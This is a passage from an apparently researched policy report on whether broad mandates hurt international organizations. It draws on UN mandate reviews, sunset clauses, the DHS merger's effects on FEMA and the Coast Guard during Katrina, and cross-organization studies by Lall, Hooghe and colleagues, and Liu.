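The 2025 review contains a lot of evidence for this view. About 80 percent of the UN system's money in 2023 was voluntary, and donors earmarked more than 85 percent of that, or roughly two-thirds of all the money. More than 60 percent of government grants were for less than $1 million, and each grant brings its own overhead. On average, four UN organizations accounted for over 80 percent of the spending on each Sustainable Development Goal (the targets that states set for 2030), while up to 20 others shared the rest. All of them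 were working under the same set of goals, so fewer resolutions would not have concentrated the money.

Management failures are also easy to find. UN organizations run separate procurement, computer and personnel services, and this overlap has little to do with how many subjects the General Assembly discusses. Department heads choose which mandates to cite. The Secretary-General can already propose that the Assembly end specific work, but he admits in his review that he has not often done so.

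Some of the review's data count against Chile's view. Nearly half of the active mandates give at least one task to a named department or agency, so managers can't give all similar work to whichever one does it best. In an average year since 1990, the Assembly has passed resolutions on 20 subjects that the Economic and Social Council or the Human Rights Council also covered, and these bodies have sometimes made separate requests for reports on the same subject. In 2024 more than 15 percent of Assembly resolutions, over four times the rate in 2000, ordered new activities "within existing resources", so the states that wrote these mandates also caused the shortage of money.

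The review of reports should have been a good test, because mandates order reports directly. But the Secretariat relied mainly on the departments that write the reports to identify redundant ones. A department has little reason to propose cutting its own work, and it may not know that another department covers the same subject. The figure of 5 percent is therefore probably too low, though nobody knows by how much.

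On this evidence, mandates cause some of the duplication and make the rest harder to remove. Outside the Secretariat, where most of the money is, funding probably matters more than mandates do. Shorter and more flexible mandates could make a bigger difference inside the Secretariat, which gets only about 40 percent of its money from voluntary contributions.

### What a count of resolutions can show

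A count of resolutions is a reasonable measure of the load on diplomats, who have to negotiate and follow them. It is a much weaker measure of the breadth of the UN's work, as is Guterres's count of 209 tasks in South Sudan. If the Assembly passes nearly the same text on one subject every year for forty years, the count rises by forty, but the UN's work may not change. A single resolution can also contain dozens of new instructions.

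The number of mandates also does not show how much the work costs. At the July meeting, the Secretariat cited a resolution that asks the UN's drugs and crime office to promote sports programs. The part of the office responsible for it cites about 80 other mandates, and its approved 2025 budget for all of them was $1.6 million, or about $20,000 per mandate. Someone would have to read the mandates to find out whether the staff are overstretched or whether most of the texts ask for the same few activities, which one small team could carry out.

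The UN also can't yet say what share of its mandates staff have carried out, which would measure process performance. South Africa's delegate asked for a short paragraph in each report stating whether the mandate was being implemented and, if not, why. Outcomes are even harder to trace, since about 60 percent of UN entities lack important parts of the system that would link their spending to results. The Secretariat is expanding its online registry from about 4,000 documents to more than 40,000 and plans to connect them to budgets and reports. Until that work is done, the number of mandates doesn't show whether the UN works well or badly.

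### Would sunset clauses help?

A sunset clause ends a mandate on a set date unless states vote to renew it. A review clause only obliges them to look at the mandate, which continues if they do nothing. With a sunset clause, the mandate's supporters have to act to save it, whereas normally its opponents have to act to end it.

A sunset clause matters less when a mandate has committed supporters. Suppose 70 states want to keep a mandate, 50 want to end it, and the others don't vote. Under majority voting, a motion to end it would fail and a motion to renew it would pass, so the mandate survives with or without the clause. If only 30 states want to keep it, the clause lets it expire, whereas it would otherwise continue until one of the 50 opponents proposed ending it. Sunset clauses should therefore mainly remove mandates that few states still care about, which are also the easiest to ignore.

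They have more force in a body that decides by consensus, because one state could end a mandate by refusing to renew it. In the Security Council, any of the five permanent members could do so with its veto. States could then use a rule meant to clear out forgotten tasks against contested ones, such as human rights monitoring. Human rights groups are already watching efforts to lighten the Assembly's workload. The International Service for Human Rights' analysis *General Assembly reporting cuts to Special Procedures mandates* (2026) examines reductions in independent experts' reporting to the Assembly that followed a separate resolution on the working methods of the Assembly's human rights committee.

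The evidence on whether such clauses work at the UN is thin and mostly discouraging. Peacekeeping mandates come up for renewal regularly, but their task lists grew anyway. The Assembly reconsiders 215 agenda items every year, yet more than half of its resolutions on recurring subjects since 2010 have been very or extremely similar to earlier versions. The UN Secretary-General calls this default renewal "inertia" and finds it even where the instructions for review are clear. Some repetition is deliberate, because states may want to reaffirm a norm or keep pressure on a government.

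Renewal also takes work. About 3,400 active mandates have no instructions on review or termination. If states had to renew each one every four years, they would face about 850 decisions a year, though the exemptions would reduce that number and states could consider related mandates together. Small delegations, which have the most to gain from a shorter list, would struggle most with the extra meetings. Under that pressure, states might well renew everything in bulk.

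The expanded registry could provide better evidence. Researchers could compare mandates on similar subjects from the same years, some with an end date and some without, to see how many were still in force a decade later and how much their tasks had changed. They would have to account for states' tendency to put end dates on work they already expect to be temporary. The Assembly recommended expiry clauses in an earlier resolution but made them optional again in 2026, so there may be too few recent examples for a good comparison.

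## The US Department of Homeland Security: many hazards in one agency

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is a national body, but its creation is one of the best-documented mergers of agencies that deal with different hazards. The department combined 22 agencies in 2003. Hurricane Katrina tested it in 2005, and both houses of Congress, the White House and the department's inspector general investigated what went wrong. Because the merger happened all at once, researchers can compare the agencies before and after it, which is much harder when a mandate grows by a few resolutions a year.

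### FEMA before the merger

President Jimmy Carter created the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in 1979 from existing disaster offices. It had one function, emergency management, which it applied to every hazard. This work includes preparing for disasters, responding to them, helping places recover, and reducing damage in advance (mitigation). Carter had little authority to reorganize the old offices, and one participant compared the process to baking a cake with "the milk still in the bottle". Still, according to the Hoover Institution, having a single agency improved disaster response because states and the White House knew whom to call.

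FEMA's performance then varied widely. When Hurricane Andrew left nearly 200,000 people in Florida homeless in 1992, FEMA was "nowhere to be found" for three days, according to Washington Monthly. James Lee Witt took over in 1993 and made mitigation the basis of the agency's work. The State of Tennessee's *History 1990s*, written by people who had to work with FEMA, describes a complete turnaround. A former FEMA employee recalls in Truthout's *FEMA and Disaster* that President Clinton had raised Witt to Cabinet status by 1996.

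FEMA was an all-hazards agency throughout, so the breadth of its mandate explains neither its failure nor its recovery. Higher spending may explain some of the recovery. The Rockefeller Institute reports that the Clinton administration spent $24.5 billion on disaster relief, eight times as much as the Reagan administration. Access to the president may have mattered too. *Redirecting FEMA Toward Success* quotes a 1993 finding by the National Academy of Public Administration that an emergency agency's effectiveness depends on its relationship with the chief executive.

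### What the merger did to FEMA

Congress passed the Homeland Security Act in November 2002, fourteen months after the September 11 attacks. Kahan (2013) points out in *The Two Faces of DHS* that the first three parts of the department's primary mission all concern terrorism. The fourth covers natural disasters, along with everything else that the 22 agencies merged into the department already did.

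FEMA had started losing staff before it joined, but the merger made matters worse. The former employee writes in Truthout's *FEMA During the Bush Years* that from 2001 managers stopped replacing people who left a ten-person planning team. After the merger, morale plummeted and scores of career employees left, according to PBS. American City & County's *Senate Homeland Security Committee* reports that by the time of Katrina, 15 percent of FEMA's posts had been vacant for more than a year. Michael Brown, who ran FEMA from 2003, claimed that its basic operating budget had permanently shrunk by 14.8 percent since the merger, and that the agency had lost another $170 million over two years.

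FEMA also lost control of most preparedness grants. President Bush had proposed that FEMA manage all preparation for terrorism, but Congress gave part of the job to a former Justice Department office with close ties to the police. In late 2003 the first homeland security secretary, Tom Ridge, moved most grants for states and cities to that office. He and his aides thought preparing for terrorism included preventing it, which required law enforcement. Brown warned that this would cut FEMA off from the local responders it had to work with in a disaster. Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, planned to remove FEMA's remaining preparedness work.

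FEMA's mandate was therefore narrowing inside a very broad department. If agencies do better with fewer functions, FEMA should have improved.

Brown could still reach the president. According to the Senate's report, *Hurricane Katrina*, he told Bush after the 2004 Asian tsunami that FEMA could not handle a catastrophe of that size, and repeatedly asked Bush's aides for more resources. If his account is right, this access did little for FEMA while the White House cared more about terrorism.

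### What the Katrina inquiries found

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in late August 2005. More than 1,500 people died, and tens of thousands went without basic supplies for almost a week, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006). WUNC's *Report Slams Homeland Response to Katrina* (2006) reports that the department's inspector general concluded that its focus on terrorism had left it unable to deal with the aftermath.

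*A Failure of Initiative*, a report by a House select committee, examined preparedness grants to states and cities. Most of the grants had to have a terrorism purpose. Federal officials refused New Orleans's request to buy inexpensive flat-bottomed boats for flood rescues. Alabama held about 50 training exercises a year, almost all with a terrorist scenario, although state officials thought natural disasters were far more likely.

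However, some of the money helped with natural disasters. In fiscal year 2004 the grants paid for more than $1 billion of equipment that the department called dual-use, including $925 million for communications and $140 million for chemical protection suits. Radios work as well in a hurricane as in an attack, but chemical suits are much less useful in a flood. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in July 2005 that 30 of the 36 capabilities first responders needed applied to both terrorist attacks and other disasters. It concluded that the department's planning supported an all-hazards approach. The harm therefore came more from what the grant rules excluded, such as the boats, than from what responders learned.

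The Senate committee wanted to dissolve FEMA and replace it, according to Government Technology's *Hurricane Katrina Report and Recommendations Pass Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee*. Congress instead passed the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Emergency Management Policy Changes After Hurricane Katrina* explains that the act reorganized FEMA and expanded its powers. The act also forbids the secretary to "substantially or significantly reduce" FEMA's functions, an unusual protection for an agency from its own department.

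### Other explanations for the failure

The merger was only one of several things that went wrong. Senator Joe Lieberman said Brown claimed to have understood the danger before the storm but that "his leadership did not reflect it". The House Select Committee found that department officials thought their plan for catastrophes covered only disasters with little or no warning. The supplies they sent ahead satisfied Louisiana but were far too few. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Katrina report blasts Bush, White House*, New Orleans had neglected its emergency planning for years.

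The storm also devastated 90,000 square miles, an area about the size of the United Kingdom. The House committee thought FEMA's response was in some respects its largest ever and might have been enough for a lesser disaster.

The hurricanes of September 2004 are a useful comparison with Katrina because FEMA was already part of the department and the response went well. Dave Liebersbach, president of the National Emergency Management Association, credited programs that predated the merger. In April 2005 he warned that FEMA would fail in a similar season five years later if the department kept neglecting other hazards. Katrina came four months after his warning. The contrast fits his theory of gradual decline, but also the simpler explanation that Katrina was a much bigger disaster.

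The Coast Guard was in the same department and did very well, rescuing nearly half of the 75,000 people stranded in New Orleans. FEMA had also failed after Hurricane Andrew, when it was an independent agency. An agency's performance therefore didn't depend only on whether it belonged to a terrorism-focused department. The lost staff and grants are still good evidence that the merger weakened FEMA, but nobody has shown how many of the failures in New Orleans these losses caused. Sobel and Leeson (2006), in *Flirting with Disaster*, doubt that any reorganization would help much, because they think the federal government lacks the information and incentives to coordinate relief.

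### Did the merger squeeze older work?

*Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, 2006) argues that the loss of resources for older missions was partly deliberate. Bush first opposed a new department, then proposed one far larger than anyone else had suggested. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast think he changed his mind partly to avoid losing a major fight in Congress, but more importantly to weaken domestic programs, such as environmental regulation, without attacking them openly. Giving agencies new security duties without promising them more money would force them to take resources from their older work. They argue that the merger also damaged homeland security.

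The squeeze could have happened whether or not anyone intended it, and the evidence for the motive is indirect. The White House pledged that the reorganization would cost nothing extra, and it considered adding the agencies that regulate aviation and nuclear power. Cohen and colleagues find these choices hard to explain on security grounds, but they concede that how far Bush and his advisers planned the result "must await the judgment of history".

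The Coast Guard is their main example. Besides guarding ports, it rescues sailors, enforces fishing laws and limits oil spills. *Running Aground* (Cuéllar, 2007) reports that after the attacks, its boats, ships and aircraft spent a third fewer hours protecting marine life, 43 percent fewer on marine safety and 64 percent fewer on environmental protection. The Coast Guard's yearly spending on environmental protection fell from more than $250 million in 2001 to less than $150 million in 2005. Elsewhere in the department, officials referred far fewer customs violations for prosecution, and former Agriculture Department inspectors had little reason to emphasize pests and plant disease.

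One problem with this argument is that the hours fell before the Coast Guard had finished moving into the department, so the attacks must have caused much of the drop. Cuéllar's count of new regulations does cover the period after the move. The Coast Guard had issued about one economically significant safety or environmental rule a year since the mid-1990s, then issued none in its first four years in the department. If such rules had still come at random at the old rate, a four-year gap would have had only about a 2 percent chance of occurring. But the Coast Guard blamed the delay of one major oil-spill rule on its counterterrorism workload, which would have been heavy in any department.

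GAO's *Coast Guard Programs* (2004) is more reassuring. The Coast Guard's operating budget rose 32 percent after inflation between 2001 and 2003. Hours on most older tasks fell, but results generally held steady or improved in the programs GAO could assess.

| Program | Change in hours from before the attacks to 2003 | Result in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | −22% | Saved over 87% of mariners in distress; target 85% |
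| Enforcing domestic fishing laws | −26% | About 97% of the fishermen it checked complied, little changed from 2001 |
| Stopping undocumented migrants | +81% | Stable, but just short of the target |

GAO also warned that the Coast Guard does most of its marine safety and environmental work without boats or aircraft, which makes the 43 and 64 percent drops unreliable measures of that work. Cuéllar disputes this, arguing that safety inspections are hard to do without equipment. He also objects that the fishing figure covers only boats the Coast Guard boarded. If it boards fewer boats, more fishermen may break the law unseen while the compliance rate stays the same.

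Even the overall shift in money is uncertain. Cuéllar reports that the share of the department's spending on work other than homeland security fell from 40 percent in 2003 to 10 percent in 2006. Kahan, using the department's yearly budget documents, puts that share between about a quarter and a third for the whole decade. Cuéllar leaves out emergency spending, and the government has no agreed definition of homeland security, so either figure could change a great deal if officials classified FEMA differently. Kahan worries that the inherited tasks will distract the department from security, which is the opposite of Cuéllar's concern.

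Security tasks also compete with each other. As migration by sea rose, the Coast Guard cut its hours on drug interdiction by 62 percent, according to Military Times' *Coast Guard hurt drug interdiction by focusing on migrants, GAO says* (2026). Its drug seizures fell from 218 in 2021 to 112 in 2023. The Coast Guard also blamed more rescue calls and cleverer smugglers, but migrant and drug interdiction need the same ships and crews.

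### Many hazards or many functions

FEMA's mandate in the 1990s was broad because it covered many hazards, but the work was similar for each. An evacuation needs buses, shelters, food and working radios whether the cause is a flood or a bomb, and the overlap that GAO found suggests large savings from preparing for both together. DHS's mandate after 2003 was also broad, but it combined many kinds of work, including policing borders, collecting customs duties, inspecting ships and insuring homes against floods. Its leaders knew that people would judge them mainly on terrorism, and the multitask model predicts that effort will shift toward the task that is rewarded.

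The department damaged FEMA most when it split preparedness by hazard, with one office for terrorism and another for everything else. Brown complained that this divided a single all-hazards mission into "two artificially separate preparedness categories". The case therefore gives some support to covering many hazards within one function, but it also shows the risk of putting that function under leaders who care mostly about one hazard.

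The merger may also have helped by reducing congressional influence over disaster spending. *The Political Economy of FEMA* finds that states with members on the congressional committees overseeing FEMA received more disaster money before the merger but not after it. States that mattered politically to the president still got more disaster declarations.

One hazard would probably take over an international body's work more slowly than it did at DHS. DHS answers to one government, so a president and Congress who agreed on terrorism could reorder the work of 22 agencies within months. An international body's member states fear different hazards, and few could impose their choice on the rest, although donors could still make one hazard dominant through earmarked grants. Correcting the imbalance would also take longer, because members would first have to agree that something had gone wrong. Congress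 passed a law to protect FEMA about a year after Katrina.

### Proposals to separate or shrink FEMA

Legal protection has not settled FEMA's position. Legal Planet's *Noem's Disastrous Reign at FEMA* (2026) argues that Kristi Noem seriously damaged the agency as homeland security secretary and that FEMA needs its special status restored. The second Trump administration at first wanted to eliminate FEMA. *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA* (Hersher, 2026) reports that David Richardson, who led the agency for part of 2025, worked toward that goal but now says the administration has given it up. *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress* (Frank, 2026) reports that Cameron Hamilton became the agency's first permanent administrator of Trump's second term in August 2026.

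Some proposals would break up the merger. Project 2025's *Mandate for Leadership*, a conservative plan for government, would move FEMA to the Interior or Transportation Department and the Coast Guard to Justice or Defense. A bipartisan House bill, the FEMA Act, would take FEMA out of DHS (Recamara 2026, *NAMIC urges Congress to pass FEMA reform bill amid mounting disaster backlog*). A House committee passed the bill in 2025, but the full House had not voted on it by mid-July 2026 (Davidson 2026, *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill*). At a hearing that month, supporters said the bill would make aid easier to get (Newhouse 2026, *FEMA overhaul proposal spotlighted by bipartisan lawmakers*).

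Other proposals would make FEMA do less. A panel appointed by Trump has recommended changes that would limit survivors' access to aid and shift more of the burden to states, according to an analysis covered in CBS News' *New analysis warns FEMA overhaul would make disaster aid harder to access*. In *Last Chance*, Richardson describes a leaked FEMA memo that calls for winding down routine disaster assistance within six months. He likes the idea but doubts it will happen, because he thinks political appointees are too afraid of the headlines. He would cut headquarters from about 6,000 people to at most 1,000, a figure from his own team's analysis.

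If FEMA left the department, it would no longer compete with border security and counterterrorism for the secretary's attention. Shrinking FEMA would leave that competition in place and could make it even harder to keep experienced staff for the next storm on Katrina's scale.

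## Comparisons across many organizations

In each case so far, something else changed along with the mandate, such as the budget, the leadership or the size of the disaster. Comparing dozens of organizations should average out some of the effects of these other changes, if researchers can measure both breadth and performance.

In *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), Lall compared 53 organizations using what he describes as the first quantitative dataset on their performance. He measured performance using assessments by the British, Australian, Danish, Dutch and Swedish governments. He also surveyed the head of every organization about how it made decisions in practice.

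### Freedom from state interference

Lall argues that states set up an organization to pursue a common aim but are later tempted to use it for their own national aims, so staff who can resist this pressure should get better results. Many economists expect the opposite, because staff who escape control may pursue bigger budgets or more influence for themselves.

He scored each organization's freedom on six points. Three are whether the staff propose policies, draft the budget and set the governing body's agenda. The fourth is whether that body decides by majority vote or lets any state block a decision. The last two are the shares of money that come from private contributors and from the organization's own earnings. He then scored the formal rules on the same six points.

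Each extra point of freedom in practice was associated with a performance rating 0.11 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, after adjustment for the organization's age, staff numbers and field offices. The estimate for freedom on paper was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. Freedom in practice predicted the ratings given by every government except Denmark's, which had rated only 17 of the organizations.

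Success could also cause freedom, since states may leave a well-run organization alone. To address this, Lall used the technical complexity of an organization's work as an instrumental variable, reasoning that governments find it hard to meddle in what they don't understand. But one of his measures of complexity is the share of senior managers with a graduate qualification in their field. Such managers may do better work however much governments interfere, and Lall concedes that he can't rule this out.

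The 2017 study does not test mandate breadth. Its main regressions do not include the number of policy areas an organization covers. The additional checks control for an organization's field, such as health or education, but not for how many fields it works in.

### The one direct estimate of breadth

In his 2023 book, Lall added the missing control, a count of each organization's policy areas. He counted a policy area only if the organization mentioned it in its founding document or mission statement, had at least one office dedicated to it, and made policy in it. His data now covered 54 organizations and ratings from 2008 to 2018, and included a sixth assessor, the Multilateral Organisation Performance Assessment Network (MOPAN), a group of 18 donor countries.

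| Ratings by | Change in rating per extra policy area | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | +0.09 | 0.30 |
| Denmark | +0.61 | 0.48 |
| MOPAN | +0.25 | 0.28 |
| Netherlands | −0.35 | 0.30 |
| Sweden | −0.47 | 0.45 |
| United Kingdom | −0.16 | 0.17 |
| Average of all six | −0.11 | 0.17 |

None of these estimates is statistically significant, and before averaging, three are positive and three are negative. For the average rating, the data are compatible with a change per extra policy area of between a drop of about 0.43 and a rise of about 0.22. Freedom from interference has a much clearer relationship with performance. An increase of one standard deviation in freedom is associated with a rating 0.73 higher, while an increase of one standard deviation in the number of policy areas is associated with a rating 0.06 lower. Even at the pessimistic end of the range, that drop for policy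 areas would be only about 0.25.

This is evidence against a large effect of breadth, but only over the narrow range Lall observed. No organization in his data scores above three policy areas. The mean of 1.39 and standard deviation of 0.57 imply that about 65 percent of his 293 yearly observations have one area, 30 percent have two and only 4 percent, or about a dozen, have three. A measure that gives even the World Bank at most three areas is too coarse to detect the harm the Bank's critics have in mind, which would come from adding an eighteenth subcategory to a list of seventeen.

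Adjusting for freedom and breadth at the same time could also understate the harm from breadth. If a broad mandate leads donors to interfere, as it may have at the WHO, it would lower performance partly by reducing freedom, and the estimate for breadth would leave that part out. Suppose each extra policy area reduced freedom by 0.3 points on Lall's scale. By his estimate, ratings would then fall by about 0.2, on top of the 0.11 in the table. His regressions that explain freedom leave out the number of policy areas, so they can't show whether breadth reduces freedom. Anyone could check, because Lall's *Performance of International Organizations Project (PIIP) dataset* (2022) is public.

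### The World Bank and two food agencies

Lall's ranking of the 54 organizations by their average donor score does not line up with breadth.

| Organization | Main work | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank | Lending in almost every sector | 1 |
| Asian Development Bank | Lending, mostly for infrastructure and farming | 4 |
| Multilateral Fund for the Montreal Protocol | Phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer | 8 |
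| World Food Programme (WFP) | Food aid | 11 |
| IMF | Economic surveillance and crisis lending | 19 |
| UNDP | Development in general | 35 |
| WHO | All of health | 43 |
| Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) | Food and farming | 44 |
| Adaptation Fund | Adapting to climate change | 47 |
| UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction | Preventing damage from many hazards | 52 |

The World Bank ranks first, just ahead of the narrower Asian Development Bank. The same assessors scored both, which makes the two easier to compare, although the assessors judged whole institutions rather than similar projects. Narrow organizations appear near both ends of the list. The ozone fund and the Adaptation Fund each pay for work on one environmental problem, but they rank 39 places apart.

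Small differences in rank mean little, because Lall combines the ratings in more than one way and the order can change. UNAIDS ranks just below the WHO in his comparison of health bodies but 18 places above it in this ranking, so it is weaker evidence against narrow mandates than it first appeared.

Lall looks most closely at the FAO and the WFP, which are both based in Rome, include almost every state and work to improve the supply of food. The FAO has plenty of freedom under its constitution, which makes the director-general responsible for proposing programs and lets members take most decisions by majority vote. In practice, committees of government delegates propose the programs and members decide almost everything by consensus, so one state can block a plan. In 1946 large food exporters vetoed a proposed world food reserve because they feared it would lower prices.

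The WFP, founded in 1962, has resisted such pressure better. During the Cold War its staff won approval for projects in Cuba and Vietnam despite informal American opposition. Lall gives much of the credit to the WFP's roughly 1,250 nongovernmental partners, which distribute its food and lobby governments on its behalf. Pressure from these groups helped persuade the United States to accept buying food near a crisis instead of shipping it from donor countries.

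The mandates of the WFP and the FAO cover much the same subject, so the number of policy areas can't explain the gap between them. State interference could explain it, but so could the kind of work each organization does. The WFP delivers food, which donors can count, while the FAO mostly compiles data, gives advice and writes voluntary codes. This difference, which also separates Gavi from the WHO, could make the FAO look worse even if both staffs were equally competent and equally free from interference.

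Lall's cost comparison has this problem too. Administration has accounted for about a fifth of the FAO's spending for most of its history but only 7 percent of the WFP's. An organization that spent $20 million on administration and $80 million on advice would have an administrative share of 20 percent. If it also shipped $185 million worth of food with the same administrators, that share would fall to 7 percent, although administering the advice would cost just as much as before.

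### What donor ratings measure

The ratings in Lall's book combine 51 indicators of results, financial management, strategy, and how well an organization learns from its own record. Most of the indicators concern how an organization is run. Even the scores for results are judgments that officials form from documents, interviews and surveys, not direct measurements of hunger or disease. The ratings therefore fall somewhere between process performance and outcome performance.

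Some of the indicators favor certain kinds of organization. In 2011 the British assessors scored each organization's focus on poor countries, which gives development banks an advantage over bodies that set standards for everyone. For several years the Dutch assessors scored "focus on core mandate". An organization with many side projects could lose points on that item even if every project succeeded, so using the Dutch ratings to test whether breadth reduces effectiveness is partly circular.

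Lall defends the ratings by pointing out that donors agree with one another. The correlation between two donors' ratings averages 0.49, which would be surprising if each government simply favored organizations that served its foreign policy. But some of the agreement comes from shared sources, since the Danish and Dutch assessors drew on the British evaluation and most of the governments used MOPAN's surveys.

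Donors also choose which organizations to assess, mainly by how much money they give each one. An organization that performed badly enough to lose its funding might never enter the data. This could affect the findings on breadth if donors have abandoned some overextended organizations.

The ratings are still useful, because no other source compares so many organizations on a common scale. The British and Australian assessors also consulted charities, businesses and governments in poor countries as well as their own officials, and had outsiders review their work. The ratings are good evidence of which organizations informed donors consider well run, but much weaker evidence of which have the greatest effect on the world.

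### Task-specific and general-purpose organizations

Lall's sample also contains almost no organizations of the broadest kind. *A Theory of International Organization* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks 2019) divides international organizations into two types and tests its theory on 76 organizations between 1950 and 2010.

A task-specific organization, such as the International Whaling Commission, deals with one defined problem. Its treaty describes the task in some detail, and any state that the problem affects can join. A general-purpose organization, such as the European Union or the Andean Community, serves a group of countries whose peoples already have something in common. Its treaty sets open-ended goals, and the organization can take up new subjects as they arise. The EU's treaty includes a clause for problems that its drafters did not foresee.

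Hooghe and colleagues attribute this split to a tension between scale and community. Larger organizations can spread the cost of disease control or weather forecasting over more people and deal with problems that cross many borders. But governments accept open-ended joint rule more easily among countries that share norms and trust one another to interpret vague promises the same way. One dissimilar member changes a group of five a great deal but hardly affects a group of 150. Founders therefore tend either to limit membership and set a wide agenda or to admit everyone and set a narrow one.

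The choice between a broad and a narrow mandate tends to last, and Hooghe and colleagues argue that it strongly affects other features, including how much authority the organization has over its members. Organizations with broad mandates therefore usually also have small memberships, shared norms and a particular kind of treaty. If the Andean Community outperformed the whaling commission, researchers would have to account for its members having more in common before crediting its broad mandate.

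Lall's data contain little of this variation. In three-quarters of his observations, the organization has about 160 members or more, and his 54 organizations include neither the EU nor the UN as a whole. The Commonwealth Secretariat, which promotes ties among countries with a shared history, probably comes closest to a general-purpose body. It ranks 53rd, but one organization is too few to draw a conclusion from. His estimate mostly compares worldwide organizations that cover one policy area with those that cover two.

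These are ideal types, and real organizations can mix them. The UN combines an agenda almost as wide as a national government's with nearly universal membership. The WHO counts as narrow because health is one policy area, but its goal is as open-ended as any in the treaty of a general-purpose organization.

### Decisions and survival

Other researchers study what organizations decide rather than relying on donor opinion. Lall cites work by Tallberg, Sommerer and their colleagues on policy productivity, or how much policy an organization adopts. *Introducing the Intergovernmental Policy Output Dataset (IPOD)* describes a collection of nearly 37,000 policy acts that 13 organizations adopted between 1980 and 2015, an average of about 80 a year per organization.

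Research has found that organizations are better at making decisions when states pool their authority, for instance by giving up individual vetoes. This finding is about voting rules rather than breadth, but it fits Lall's view that organizations perform worse when any one state can block them.

The effects of breadth are hard to test by counting decisions. An organization with ten policy areas has more to decide than one with two, so it will probably adopt more policies even if it handles each area badly. The decisions counted also range from admitting new members to setting routine staffing rules. All 13 organizations in the dataset work on several issues, so they can't be compared with single-issue bodies. Researchers could still follow each organization over time and check whether decisions in its older areas became rarer after its agenda grew.

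Survival is easier to observe, but it can mislead in two ways. Some organizations survive as what the political scientist Julia Gray calls "zombies", with an office and a budget but little real activity. Suppose 80 of 100 broad organizations survive, 30 of them as zombies, and 60 of 100 narrow ones survive, five of them as zombies. The broad group would have the higher survival rate but fewer working organizations, 50 against 55. A narrow organization may also close because it has finished its job, which a study of survival would count as a death.

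### What drives expansion

All these comparisons take breadth as given and examine its effects. *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (Liu, 2026) instead examines why organizations broaden, using 630,500 job postings from 234 organizations between 2007 and 2024. Job postings can show this broadening because an organization that starts working on climate change, for example, usually has to find people who understand it, and its advertisements describe the tasks and skills it wants.

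Liu argues that senior staff start most expansions, but only in directions that their organization's leading state will reward. The leading state is the one whose support matters most to the organization's funding, leadership and survival. Staff want secure careers and interesting work, and both depend on that state's attention, so they move toward its priorities before it tells them to.

To test this, Liu used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Liu studied changes around two events, the negotiations leading to the 2015 Paris climate agreement and the release of ChatGPT in 2022, which made climate change and artificial intelligence much more prominent everywhere. Suppose, for example, that climate work rose from 2 to 6 percent of postings in organizations whose leading state made climate a priority, and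 from 2 to 3 percent in the others. The estimated effect of the state's priority would be the difference between the two increases, or 3 percentage points. The method assumes that both groups would have changed equally if their leading states had cared equally about the issue.

Organizations expanded into the new subjects only when their leading state gave those subjects priority, and they retreated when it lost interest. After Donald Trump won the 2016 election, climate work declined in organizations that the United States dominated. Liu also interviewed 14 staff members with experience at 11 organizations, who mostly said that senior management had initiated expansion rather than responding to direct instructions.

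These results help reconcile the histories of UNDP and the IMF, where the heads proposed new work and governments approved it afterward. They also explain why the IMF could cut its climate coverage so quickly after American policy changed. But the IMF's earlier growth fits them less well. In 2023 a senior official in the Biden administration, which supported climate action, said that "the IMF should not be experts on climate issues". Liu treats such complaints as marking the limit of what the leading state will tolerate. This reading is plausible but makes the theory harder to refute, because both encouragement and objections from Washington can fit it.

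Job postings also have weaknesses. Liu considers them unbiased because organizations write them to recruit staff, not to send political signals. But managers who want to impress their leading state have a reason to mention its favorite subject in advertisements for fairly ordinary jobs. It is similarly unclear whether the World Bank's climate figures reflect changes in work or only in labels. Postings also miss employees whom managers move to new tasks without advertising.

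### Why the cause of expansion matters

If organizations expand where their leading state wants them to, they tend to gain that state's goodwill, and often its money, at the same time. This support can hide any harm that breadth does. Suppose each new subject lowers an organization's performance by 0.2 points, but the support that comes with it raises performance by 0.3. A researcher who sees only the total will find that expansion improved performance by 0.1. When the state loses interest and the organization drops the subject, it gains 0.2 but loses 0.3 in support, so narrowing will appear to have done harm.

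The ratings could make this worse. A government that has encouraged an organization to work on climate change may also be one of the donors that grade it, and may give it a better grade for doing that work.

The bias can also make broad mandates look more harmful than they are. When the UN General Assembly orders new activities "within existing resources", for example, researchers could blame breadth for harm that came from the lack of money. They therefore need to know who wanted each expansion and who paid for it, as well as how many subjects the organization covers.

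An election can't serve as an instrumental variable for breadth unless researchers find a way to separate its effect on breadth from its other effects. Trump's victory in 2016 had nothing to do with how well any particular organization was run, and it changed the subjects that several of them worked on. But an election can also change organizations' funding, their leadership and the support they get from Washington.

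### What the datasets cannot yet show

Each existing dataset has only part of what a fair test of breadth needs. Lall has performance ratings but a very coarse count of policy areas. Liu's postings provide detailed evidence of what organizations do, but not of whether they do it well. Hooghe and colleagues cover six decades and much broader organizations, but they set out to explain how states design organizations, not to assess whether those organizations succeed.

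A reasonable next step would be to combine Liu's job postings with Lall's ratings, which overlap from 2008 to 2018. For organizations in both datasets, researchers could calculate how evenly the advertised jobs were spread across fields, much as the peacekeeping index does for tasks. They could then check whether ratings fell after the work became more scattered, adjusting for budgets and the leading state's priorities. This would measure fragmentation as well as breadth, and it would detect growth that occurred without a change in the mandate.

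The combined data would still rely on donors' opinions to measure results. Some fields have better outcome measures, such as deaths from a disease or the size of a fish stock, but no common unit exists for comparing a recovered fish stock with a prevented epidemic. Counting policy areas also can't distinguish an agency that prepares only for floods from one that prepares for floods, earthquakes and eruptions, since both work on disasters. These data therefore can't show whether an all-hazards body performs better or worse than several hazard-specific ones.

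## Proposals for a single body on catastrophic risk

No existing organization is responsible for nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid strikes and giant volcanic eruptions together, so nobody can measure how well such a body works. The proposals for one differ most in what it would do. A convening mechanism would bring existing organizations together in a crisis, while an assessment panel would study the risks and report on them. A coordinator would divide work among other organizations and resolve overlaps between them, and a regulator would set rules for states and check that they comply. A regulator needs inspectors and legal powers, but a convening mechanism can manage with borrowed staff, so evidence against one may have little bearing on the other.

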